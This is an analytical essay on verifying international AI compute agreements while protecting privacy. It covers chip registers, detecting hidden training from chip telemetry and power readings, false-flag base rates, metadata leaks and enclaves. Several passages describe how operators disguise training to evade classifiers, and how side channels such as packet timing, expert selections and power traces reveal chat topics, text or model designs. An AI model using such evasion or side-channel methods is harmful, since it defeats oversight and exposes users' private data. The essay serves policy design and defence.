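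### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop training runs above a chosen size. They want much the same chip register as the treaty drafts, but rely more on cloud companies. Customers who wanted a large amount of compute would have to prove their identity and describe their project. The provider would log all access and usage under the customer's name, and regulators could inspect the logs and the configuration of the provider's systems.

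No item in that list is content, but together they come close. A description of a project shows what a company is working on, and a log of every access shows which of its people were working and when. The authors do not say how detailed the logs should be or when providers should delete them. Monthly chip-hours would be enough for most customers if the aim is to catch training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a possible ceiling the authors mention.

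A more ambitious proposal is to seal each powerful chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer but report only what the rules required. It would also attach a receipt to the chip's results, recording how many operations had gone into them. Adding up the receipts from the random starting weights to the finished model would give the training run's total FLOP without a regulator having to see the data.

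In principle, this is more accurate than counting chip-hours and discloses less. But the supervising processor has access to everything, so privacy depends on its design and on whoever can update its software. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the design open for all sides to check, and they expect the research to take several years.

Under model locking, another of the paper's proposals, chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and the developer could not release the model until an oversight body supplied the key. In one version, chips held by the oversight body could decrypt the model and run it, which would give that body access to content even if it never used it. The paper mentions splitting the key so that several parties must agree before anyone can use it, which seems the least a careful designer should accept.

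### When intelligence services supply the rest

A treaty body can follow strict rules even if the governments around it do not. Both drafts rely on "national technical means", an arms-control term for the ways states watch each other from a distance. During the Cold War this chiefly meant satellites, but the drafts define it to also include cyber and signals intelligence, which in practice means breaking into computers and intercepting communications. States would use these means to look for hidden data centers and secret training runs, and the treaty body would be ready to receive what they found.

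The flow of information from the monitoring body to governments is more worrying. Under *A Tentative Draft*, the agency would keep reports on declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. Scher and colleagues would have their technical body pass everything it receives or generates, including monitoring data and inspection results, to the United States and China. The body "does not filter or withhold information" from either. The same article tells the body to protect commercial secrets and tells inspectors to pass on only what is relevant. These rules may reassure Brazil or a private company about leaks to third parties, but they don't protect either from the two governments with the most capable intelligence services.

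Scher and colleagues make a fair point that neither power would stop its own work on an international official's word that the other was complying, so each wants the raw material to judge for itself. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, some of it on Americans. One could conclude that limits on the treaty body are pointless because intelligence agencies will get the data anyway.

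That goes too far. An intelligence service trying to break into a well-defended data center may fail and risks being caught, while an inspector with a legal right to stand next to the machines has neither problem. Limits on the body therefore matter for anything that only the body can get, such as training data or weights. They cannot reduce the spying that states already do, but they can stop the treaty from adding to it. The limits must prevent the body from collecting the material at all, because under a rule of full sharing, everything in its files goes to Washington and Beijing.

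A better draft would share the register and the results of checks with both powers, since chip counts and yes-or-no answers are most of what they need to trust each other. It would also limit what states send to the body. A state that suspected a secret training run could report the location, the dates and an estimate of the compute, without including the intercepted messages it had relied on. This would make the tip harder to judge, but the body could ask for an inspection.

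Both drafts also need a repair to the clause that forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by national technical means. When those means were satellites, the clause stopped countries from hiding missiles under covers. Now that they include signals intelligence, a government could argue that a company conceals its activities by encrypting its customers' traffic. The drafters probably did not intend this, and one sentence stating that encrypting user data does not count as concealment would rule it out.

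## Telling training from other work by outside signals

A developer that reports training hours as inference can pass a check of its totals against the provider's bill. To catch this, a monitoring body needs evidence of what the chips were doing. Physical readings such as power draw provide some, because training and inference put different loads on a chip. In 2026, researchers tested several methods of using such readings to tell the two apart, and most worked well on ordinary jobs. The methods also raise false alarms, each of which gives an official a reason to look inside an innocent customer's job.

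### How training looks from outside

When a model answers a question, it runs a forward pass, in which data move through its weights in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an update, which makes those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model over it.

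A large training run also makes the power draw of the whole data center rise and fall about once a second, because thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Inference usually has no such regular pattern, because users send requests at irregular times and the servers keep regrouping them.

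Training and inference also differ in their memory use and network traffic. During the weight update in training, a chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, and its power draw dips briefly. In inference, reading the user's prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, while the speed of writing the answer depends mainly on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Chips that train a model together must exchange large sets of corrections to the weights, whereas a chatbot's answers need very little bandwidth.

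### From readings to a flag

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that measure the chips' activity. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which the chip sends and receives data. Reading the counters doesn't noticeably slow the job, and it gives no access to code, training data or weights.

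A program then cuts the readings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 features for each one. These include averages, measures of variation, and how closely the power readings match those from a few seconds earlier. The pattern over time matters because other work can look like training in a snapshot. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 awkward non-training set-ups on one type of chip, and in 101 of them the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic was in the range typical of training.

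The features go to a classifier, a program that sorts new cases by their similarity to labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest, which takes a vote among several hundred decision trees. The forest decides whether a job is AI and, if so, whether it is training or inference. For the decision about training, they left out the absolute levels of power and memory to keep the classifier from memorising particular models or chips. The classifier outputs a probability and flags the job if that probability is above a threshold the monitoring body chooses.

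The tests covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. The classifier correctly labeled 98.2 percent of the 30-second windows. It caught 98.9 percent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as 30.

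A classifier's accuracy on an unfamiliar chip depended on which chips its examples came from. A classifier built on one data-center chip was more than 90 percent accurate on another, but one built on a consumer chip was often less than 50 percent accurate on data-center chips, which is worse than chance. With examples from eight chip models, accuracy on the ninth was always above 99 percent. That test is easier than it sounds, because the same programs may have appeared among the examples from the other chips. No run used more than eight chips. The tests also left out services that answer many users at once, which a monitoring body would see most often in a commercial data center.

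Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately improving the disguises and the classifier. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Under new disguises whose designers had not studied the classifier, it caught an average of 95.2 percent of training. When the designers had studied its inner workings, it caught between 43 and 87 percent.

A monitoring body therefore has a reason to keep its classifier secret, but outsiders can't check that a secret program reads only nine counters. A sensible compromise would be to publish the list of readings and the code that computes the features, and to keep only the finished classifier secret.

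All these results assume that nobody has altered the readings. This is a fair assumption when a customer rents chips, because the provider controls the machines. A company that owns its machines could send the monitoring body false readings, so the results apply to such a company only if secure hardware protects the counters, the connection and the monitoring software.

More detailed readings can slow a job far more. WAVE, another system from 2026, uses 24 counters from a debugging tool. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. No data center could run that slowly all the time. WAVE's accuracy can't be compared with that of systems that detect training, because it sorts inference jobs by model family and doesn't separate them from training.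 A monitoring body also doesn't need to know which model family a customer is using.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that operators have declared 1,000 jobs as something other than training, and that 10 of them are training. The monitoring body takes one 30-second reading of each job. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, it gets:

10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 true flags

990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30 false flags

Only 10 of the 40 flags, or 25 percent, are correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97 percent were correct, but more than 60 percent of the runs were training. Where undeclared training is rare, even a small error rate on other jobs produces more false flags than correct ones.

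| Situation among 1,000 jobs | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 are undeclared training | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| Only 1 is undeclared training | 1.0 | 30.6 | 3% |
| 10 are, with disguises that cut recall to 43% | 4.3 | 30.3 | 12% |
| 10 are, and the false-positive rate is 0.1% | 9.9 | 1.0 | 91% |

Constant monitoring makes this worse if every flagged window counts. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so an innocent job would get about 88 false flags a day if the errors were random.

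An official with 40 flagged jobs knows that about 10 of the flags are correct but not which ones, and the readings that produced the flags can't identify them. The operator's denial proves little, because an operator hiding a training run would deny it too. Reading the code would settle most cases quickly, so officials will want to do it, especially if they have recently missed a dangerous training run. But if they opened every flagged job, about three out of four would be false alarms, and some of those would be chatbots with users' messages in memory.

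The choice of threshold is therefore partly a decision about privacy. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set it low and accept more false flags, and a compute provider to set it high to spare its customers. A monitoring body that has to stay away from content should also set it high. A large training run lasts for weeks, so a run missed in one window can still be detected in later ones.

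### Sensors that the operator does not control

A monitoring body that doesn't trust the counters can measure the chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data, compared with 55 percent for always guessing "training". The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update.

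If the monitoring body owns a probe and can keep the operator from tampering with it, the operator can't falsify the readings and can only change the work itself. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. They tested each disguise against a classifier whose examples included the other disguises, and it caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. On the four models for which they list the slowdown, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. However, somebody has to install and guard the probes, probably by staying on site. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where the monitoring body can trust neither the chip nor its host computer, but those measurements still run on the operator's hardware.

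Gargiulo and Kulp took about 10 million samples a second. With 256 times fewer samples, accuracy fell only to 95 percent. A monitoring body should accept that loss, because finer recordings may also reveal details of the model or the data.

A probe can also check whether a chip is doing what its operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that a state could easily fool a general classifier. They suggested letting an inspector review the code of an approved job once and record the chip's power draw while it ran. Afterwards the inspector would only compare new readings with the recording. The inspector would see content only once, under supervision, which is a reasonable trade-off if the operator rarely changes its code.

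*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether supply current can reveal training, using one H200 GPU and a small language model. The detection program had only recordings of declared work (reading prompts, writing answers and idling) to compare against, and it flagged anything unlike them. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows containing training, including disguised training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 short episodes of hidden training, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

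At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 20,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The monitoring body could reduce this number by responding only when probes on many chips in the same job raised alarms together. The rate is uncertain because the tested chip was busy for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

The recordings must cover everything the operator has declared. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of them, the program flagged all prompt-reading. Faulty recordings can also cause the monitor to miss training. The body would have to supervise the recordings and occasionally test the monitor on known training work.

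Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published. The one whose examples included disguised training labelled every window of prompt-reading as training. False alarms are therefore not always random, and a company whose normal work resembles training might set one off every day.

A single power meter for a whole data center could be less intrusive. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated power data, since companies keep real measurements at this scale private. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. In five-minute windows, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows without training.

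The researchers then combined the windows over a day, using a rule meant to limit false alarms to 0.1 percent of runs that weren't training. The method still caught 87 percent of training runs under the most effective disguise they found, which nearly doubled the compute needed for training in a small-scale test. Among the 1,000 jobs in the example, the method would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about one. If real data centers behave like the simulation, a designer should prefer a power meter for the whole building to a probe on every chip, because the building's total power use reveals very little about any user.

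All these methods depend on training and inference continuing to look different. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the signatures of training and inference may converge as the two kinds of work become more alike. A monitoring body would then need another way to check what an operator says it is running.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting asks whether the declared jobs explain all the computing that took place. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three ways to do it with sensors outside the chips. The simplest is to count the hours when chips were active and compare them with the hours that the declared jobs should have taken:

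chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares jobs totalling 8 × 10^24 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, those jobs account for 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million would be enough for about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the threshold at which both treaty drafts ban training. But if the operator's programs reached only 31 percent utilisation, the declared jobs would account for every hour.

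An honest but inefficient operator could therefore look guilty. Baker and colleagues would base the expected utilisation on what operators can achieve in practice, and have the monitoring body help inefficient operators reach it. Giving such help is an unusual role for an inspector, but it would prevent some false alarms without anyone reading users' messages.

Baker and colleagues' other two methods are to match each chip's physical signature to a declared job, as Kimpson did, and to estimate the number of operations from power draw. Estimating operations is difficult because the energy each one uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Suppose a declared job could have used 100 to 130 megawatt-hours, and the energy for cooling and idling is uncertain by 10. Meter readings then couldn't rule out 40 megawatt-hours of hidden work.

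Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these uncertainties on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for its declared type of work, which is too high a limit to be useful. The limit fell to 0.059, or about 6 percent, when they assumed that the verifier could rerun the declared work and knew the chips' operating conditions. Rerunning the work requires its code and data, so much of the extra precision depends on some machine having access to content. Even at 6 percent, the hidden capacity of 20,000 H100s over 90 days would be about 9 × 10^24 operations.

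Another option is to make large training runs impractical on some chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough for text answers but not for the corrections that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code, and the monitoring body could then leave those chips out of its accounts. The limits might hamper image or video services, and they could fail if developers found ways to train with less communication. For chips that only serve text chatbots, this approach may be the best for privacy, because the monitoring body would not need to classify the jobs.

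### Following up a flag without opening the job

The rules should set out what happens after a flag, because an official with no other approved next step is more likely to ask for the code. The easiest response is to take a longer reading, which removes random errors but does not help with innocent work that always looks like training. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy barely changed between 15-second and two-minute windows, which suggests that many of their errors came from such work.

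Adding a different kind of measurement, such as the volume of network traffic, should help more, because a second power sensor would often make the same mistakes as the first. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, the 30 false flags would fall to about one, and nearly all the true ones would remain.

The monitoring body can also ask the operator to explain an alarm. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not show that anyone has broken the rules. The operator may have made a mistake in its declaration or had a good reason to depart from it. It can give the start time, the number of chips and the kind of work without revealing content. If the operator says the job was prompt-reading, the body could ask it to process invented prompts for an hour, then compare the power readings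 with those from the original job. This would not prove the explanation, but a poor match would be a good reason to continue the inquiry. Operators could prevent some alarms by moving non-AI work to other chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

Site visits cost more, so they suit the few flagged cases that remain unresolved. Inspectors can count the chips, trace the cables between them, and look for power lines or generators that bypass the meter, all without logging in to a machine.

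When doubts persist, Baker and colleagues would allow gradually more intrusive checks, which could end with the monitoring body reading the operator's code, though they acknowledge that this would break confidentiality. They rank a precautionary shutdown as a stronger measure than reading the code, because it could be very expensive. But a body that is supposed to stay away from content should try briefly pausing only the flagged job before it reads the code. The operator would lose some computing time, but nobody would have read its customers' data.

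## What workload metadata can reveal

The readings used to detect training contain no messages, code or weights, which is why Rahman and Tajdari call their nine counters "content-agnostic". But an analyst may be able to infer much more from the readings than they directly record. Such inferences can expose private facts about the people who use AI, developers' trade secrets, and state secrets such as military activity, each of which needs different protection.

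### Private facts about users

Telephone records are the best-studied example. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University had more than 800 volunteers install an app that copied their phone logs. The logs listed the numbers, times and lengths of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, but not their content. According to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), the researchers inferred that one volunteer probably owned a semi-automatic rifle and that another, who had called a cardiologist, a pharmacy and a heart-monitor hotline, probably had a heart-rhythm disorder. The team matched 82 percent of the phone numbers to an identity, mostly with free online searches, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata*.

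Mutchler (2014), in *MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata*, reported earlier results for 546 participants, of whom 57 percent had called a health service, 10 percent a legal service and 8 percent a religious organisation. The researchers guessed that people belonged to the religion they phoned most, and were right for 11 of the 15 participants whose religion they could check. One woman had a long early-morning call with her sister, phoned Planned Parenthood several times two days later, and called again over the following weeks. The researchers chose not to ask her why, but they used public sources to confirm two other inferences, about a heart condition and a rifle. These few striking cases from a small group show that such inferences are possible, but not how often they would be correct.

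Most of the inferences depended on knowing whom a person had called. The equivalent in AI is a record of which service someone connected to. Such a record reveals little if the service is a general chatbot, but a great deal if it is for people leaving a violent partner. A monitoring body would learn this from a provider's connection logs, but not from counts of chip-hours per company.

Connections to a general chatbot can also reveal the topic. Chatbots usually send an answer a few word fragments at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could use packet sizes and timing to detect questions about one sensitive topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They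 mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, then tested their classifiers on phrasings left out of the training data.

For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms, even with 10,000 other conversations for each one. The projection is shakier than it sounds. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of flags that are correct falls from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when the observer tries to find half of the conversations. A single false alarm among 2,343 harmless questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would explain the whole drop:

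0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 ÷ 2,343) ≈ 10.5%

The test was too small to show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000, and McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the results conservatively. But an observer could become more certain by watching the same person over several conversations. OpenAI and Microsoft have since started adding random text to each message to disguise its length, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical for now.

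The length of an answer can reveal information about it, even without access to the packets. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which the number of tokens revealed the language of a translation. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) cites a system that inferred users' attributes from their patterns of use over time. Companies might want traffic analysis to find unapproved AI agents on their computers, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) warns that inferring topics comes "uncomfortably close to the content", and a compute monitor has even less reason than a company to infer them.

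Some readings from inside the data center are almost equivalent to the text. Many language models are divided into sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied a model with 24 layers that picks 4 of 32 experts in each. There are 35,960 ways to pick them, so a record of the choices can hold up to:

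24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits per token

Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes only 18 bits. The model's actual expert choices carry much less information than the maximum possible, but Nuriyev and Kulp still used them to recover 91.2 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages. They assumed that the attacker had complete records of the choices, and they did not test long passages. However, where each expert runs on its own chip, a log that recorded which chips were busy at short enough intervals would contain the same information. They recommend protecting records of expert choices as carefully as the text.

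### Trade secrets

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a chip's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. Each kind of step in a neural network draws current differently, so a program trained on 500 known networks could label the steps in an unfamiliar one. It recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. The researchers also rebuilt seven well-known image-recognition networks from the sensor readings. When trained on the original data, the copies were about as accurate as the originals. The signal depended on the kind of operation, not the numbers involved, so it revealed the networks' designs but not their weights or the images they processed.

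Much slower readings can identify a model from a short list. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read a data-center chip's own power and temperature sensors seven times a second for two minutes. Their classifier identified the correct family of language models 89 percent of the time on average. In the two families they examined further, it always identified the number of layers or of attention heads, which are parallel parts of a layer. It chose from only eight published models, so an unreleased design would be harder to identify. The eight models differed in power use and in how quickly they heated the chip. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters include power and temperature, and one reading a second would probably preserve much of that difference.

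Counters for memory in use can put an upper limit on a model's size. The total across the chips that run one copy must be at least as large as the model's parameters, and 70 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers take up 140 gigabytes. Power readings also show when a large training run starts, breaks down and finishes, which a competitor could use to make a good guess at the launch date.

### State secrets

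A military customer may need to keep the timing and amount of its computing secret, even if they reveal nothing about the model. An adversary who saw inference rise suddenly one night at a defence ministry's data center could guess that an operation was coming. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive strategic information among the risks of compute governance. The danger is greatest when a treaty body shares its files with rival governments.

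Removing the customer's name does not help if the address identifies the customer. Delaying the report and giving only a total for several months would conceal a single night of heavy use, but not the site or its size. A chip register has to include both anyway, so a country that joins one must accept that exposure or negotiate an exemption.

### A monthly total and a per-second trace

Suppose a data center with 20,000 H100s uses 14,400 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, not counting cooling. Two very different months would produce this total:

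- A chatbot service draws an average of 20 megawatts all month.
- A training run draws 25 megawatts for 18 days, and a chatbot service then draws 12.5 megawatts for 12 days.

A per-second trace of the same month contains about 2.6 million readings. Anyone who looked at it could identify the month, the hour the training run ended, any breakdowns along the way, and the times of day when people used the chatbot most, none of which the monthly total shows.

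It also hides the training run from the monitoring body. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 18 days, which is above the EU's threshold for extra duties. The body would know that a run of this size was possible but not that it had happened.

### Ways to collect less, and their costs

Taking fewer power readings is the simplest way to limit what they reveal, but it may protect less than expected. Gargiulo and Kulp could still detect training in recordings reduced to about 39,000 samples a second, close to the rate at which Maia and colleagues recovered network designs. A power meter for the whole building hides a single model better than a slower sensor on one chip, because it combines the power use of thousands of chips.

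The body could also collect just 1/720 of the data by reading each chip's counters for five seconds at a random moment every hour, since five seconds of data are enough to detect training. It would still check a two-week training run 336 times, but it would usually miss a job lasting a few minutes.

Reporting totals per facility instead of per customer hides individual customers, including any who are breaking the rules, and adds little privacy where a data center has only one customer. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add up chips' readings without exposing individual ones. Each user's machine encrypts its figures in a form that a server can add without decrypting them, and the recipient can decrypt only the total. In a simulation, one server handled 100,000 chips, with an average slowdown of 0.045 percent. But the system was meant to give chip designers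 statistics from volunteers. An operator with something to hide could encrypt false figures, and nobody could see which ones were false.

A reporting threshold keeps small customers out of the body's files, but it misses developers who split a run between providers. According to Rahman and Tajdari, these developers can be caught only if each provider can recognise training on its own chips. Each provider would then have to monitor many customers it never reports, so some of the intrusion moves from the government to the provider.

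Processing the readings on site gives better protection. Nine counters read every second produce 777,600 numbers a day for each chip, but the monitoring body may need only a daily yes or no. In *openPDS*, de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014) proposed a similar arrangement for phone metadata, in which a service sends a question and receives an answer but never gets the underlying records. They preferred this to removing names because four places and times can be enough to identify someone.

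On an operator's own machines, this again depends on secure hardware. Even then, unless the site keeps its readings for a while, the body can't re-examine a doubtful verdict or run a better classifier on them. The body should also be limited to a fixed list of questions, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify one possibility in a million. Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that telemetry should be disabled for security-sensitive uses, so the counters may be off at the most secretive sites, which would then need an outside meter.

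Deleting readings limits what a thief or a later government could take, but only if it happens soon. The US government had cut the period of phone records that its analysts could search from five years to 18 months, yet the Stanford researchers needed only about six months of records for their inferences. They estimated that analysts who started from one suspect and followed two steps of calls could still reach about 25,000 people. Replacing names with codes isn't a substitute for deletion. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* argues that records of who contacted whom can still identify people much later. But once readings are deleted, investigators cannot look back at a training run that later turns out to have been dangerous. Keeping monthly totals for years and per-second readings for a few weeks would preserve the most useful part of the record.

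Adding random noise is the least promising remedy for enforcement. Noise large enough to hide an honest customer with 1,000 chips also hides a dishonest one. Running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit in the two treaty drafts. If the body receives a fresh noisy figure every day, it can average 30 of them and remove about four-fifths of the noise. McDougall and colleagues considered adding noise to their readings but found that it "unacceptably degrades" the detailed results they wanted. Adding noise makes more sense for statistics that the body publishes.

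### What to collect and what to treat as content

Some signals are metadata by definition but reveal so much that the monitoring body should handle them as if they were content.

| Signal | What it can expose | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Site address and number of chips | Location and size of military sites | Collect |
| Monthly chip-hours or energy per site | Volume of business | Collect |
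| Monthly chip-hours of customers above a threshold | Growth, rough training schedule | Collect and keep confidential |
| Building's power, twice a second | Start, end and breakdowns of training runs | Process on site, report a verdict |
| Each chip's counters, once a second | Model family and approximate size | Process on site, delete within weeks |
| Each chip's power, thousands of times a second | Model design | Treat as content |
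| Length and time of each request | Users' habits, sometimes the kind of task | Treat as content |
| Packet sizes and timing for each connection | Topics of conversations | Treat as content |
| Experts chosen for each token | The text itself | Treat as content |

The once-a-second counters are the hardest to classify. They can catch training that a monthly total would miss, and there is little evidence that they reveal what users write. Where customers rent their chips, the provider could run the classifier itself and send the body only the result. Where a company owns its chips, a meter on the building is the better choice until secure hardware protects the counters.

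## Checking a workload without reading it

A power meter may show that a building's chips spent two weeks training, but not which model they trained or on what data. It also cannot show whether the model now answering users is the one that passed its safety tests. Those facts are in the code, data and weights, but a monitoring body can still learn them if a machine examines the content and releases only the result. The methods differ mainly in who owns the machine and why the other side should trust the result.

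| Method | Where the content is | What the machine does | What the monitoring body receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | In encrypted memory on the operator's chips | Runs a known program | A signed statement of which program it loaded, and any agreed output |
| Logged fingerprints and re-execution | With the developer, then briefly in a cluster both sides trust | Repeats random pieces of a training run | Fingerprints, then a pass or fail |
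| Network taps and a sealed audit room | Always inside the data center | Repeats a random sample of jobs | Fingerprints, then a pass or fail |
| Zero-knowledge proof | With the operator | Proves mathematically that a job was as declared | The proof |

The fingerprints are hashes, which are short numbers that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A developer that hands over the hash of a model's weights reveals nothing about them, but can no longer pass off other weights as the same model. The monitoring body could catch a substitution by comparing the hash of the model that testers examined with the hash of the model now serving users. Someone could identify a short text by hashing likely messages and looking for a match. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing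 it prevents this.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, protects a program from the company that owns the computer. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how the common designs work. The chip encrypts whatever the program writes to memory, using a key that no software can read. The operator's software still controls where the data go but can read them only in encrypted form. As the machine starts up, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it. The combined result is called a measurement.

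Anyone who wants to check the machine sends it a random number. The chip returns the measurement and the random number, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The random number shows that the answer is fresh. If the measurement matches the software the person expected, their device opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the smaller company Tinfoil already run AI services this way. The user's app checks the measurement before it sends a prompt. Each company publishes its software or lets outsiders audit it, so that people can find out what software the measurement represents. The aim is to prove that the company cannot read the prompts, whereas most chatbot companies only promise to handle them properly.

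As Gloria Z points out, a monitoring body could request the same signed statement from the same machines. It would learn which software was running without seeing anyone's data. That software could also count its own operations and publish the totals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists other facts such hardware might report, including the data and training techniques a developer used.

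*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how an enclave can identify the model as well as the program:

signed statement = signature(hash of the weights, random number)

After each computation, the enclave also hashes and signs the inputs and outputs. When an input is private, its owner publishes the hash beforehand, and the checker compares the two hashes without seeing the input. Hardware signatures are slow, so one signature covers a batch of results.

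### What the signature leaves open

An enclave can truthfully attest that it is running a program that copies every message to the police, so somebody has to read the program's source code and confirm that the company built the running version from it. Ideally, anyone could build an identical copy and compare the measurements, but this is hard for AI services, whose software is complicated and often secret. A setting that the measurement doesn't cover can also change what the program does without changing the signature, a weakness that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized in its audit of WhatsApp's design.

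Verifiers must also trust the chip's manufacturer. A few companies, chiefly AMD, Intel and Nvidia, control the keys that make the signatures believable. Anyone who obtained those keys could falsely certify that a program had run, even on a chip that does not exist. Outsiders also cannot inspect a finished chip well enough to rule out a hidden flaw. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra let them study the plans for a chip's security parts, but not check whether the factory followed those plans. Researchers have also broken enclaves many times, sometimes through physical access to the hardware and sometimes with software running alongside the protected program.

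Whether the chip maker's word is enough depends on whom the verifier distrusts. A hospital worried about a careless cloud company can reasonably take Nvidia's word. The Chinese government would be foolish to take an American company's word about an American data center, and the US government would have the same problem with a Chinese chip.

Enclaves on AI chips are also newer than those on ordinary processors. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the protection has to extend across many chips and the links between them. *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not offer attested inference on the services through which they sell access to models. Nvidia's H100 and B200 support it, so the survey attributes its absence more to the companies' product decisions than to missing technology, and expects they could comply with a legal mandate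 within two or three years. But it rates none of the twenty mechanisms it assesses as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Attestation therefore suits a national regulator dealing with companies much better than a treaty between rival states.

An enclave can also verify only what runs inside it, and the operator can run something else next to it. Gloria Z calculates that 1 percent of a data center with 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 operations, the limit in both treaty drafts, in about 100 days if the chips run at full speed. At 40 percent utilisation, it would take most of a year. The body would still need compute accounting to find the chip-hours used outside the enclave.

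### Running pieces of the training again

Attestation shows which program a chip loaded, while re-execution repeats some of the work to check what the chips produced. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents a scheme for checking large training runs this way (Chinchilla was a language model of the time).

Software built into each chip would pause the job at random moments and copy the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage, keeping only a hash of the copy on the chip. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and periodic copies of the full weights. The monitoring body would at first receive only hashes of these files.

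Inspectors would then choose chips at random, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. They would not have to enter the data center, since the developer could remove the storage and ship the chips to a neutral site. The developer would have to show which training run each hash came from.

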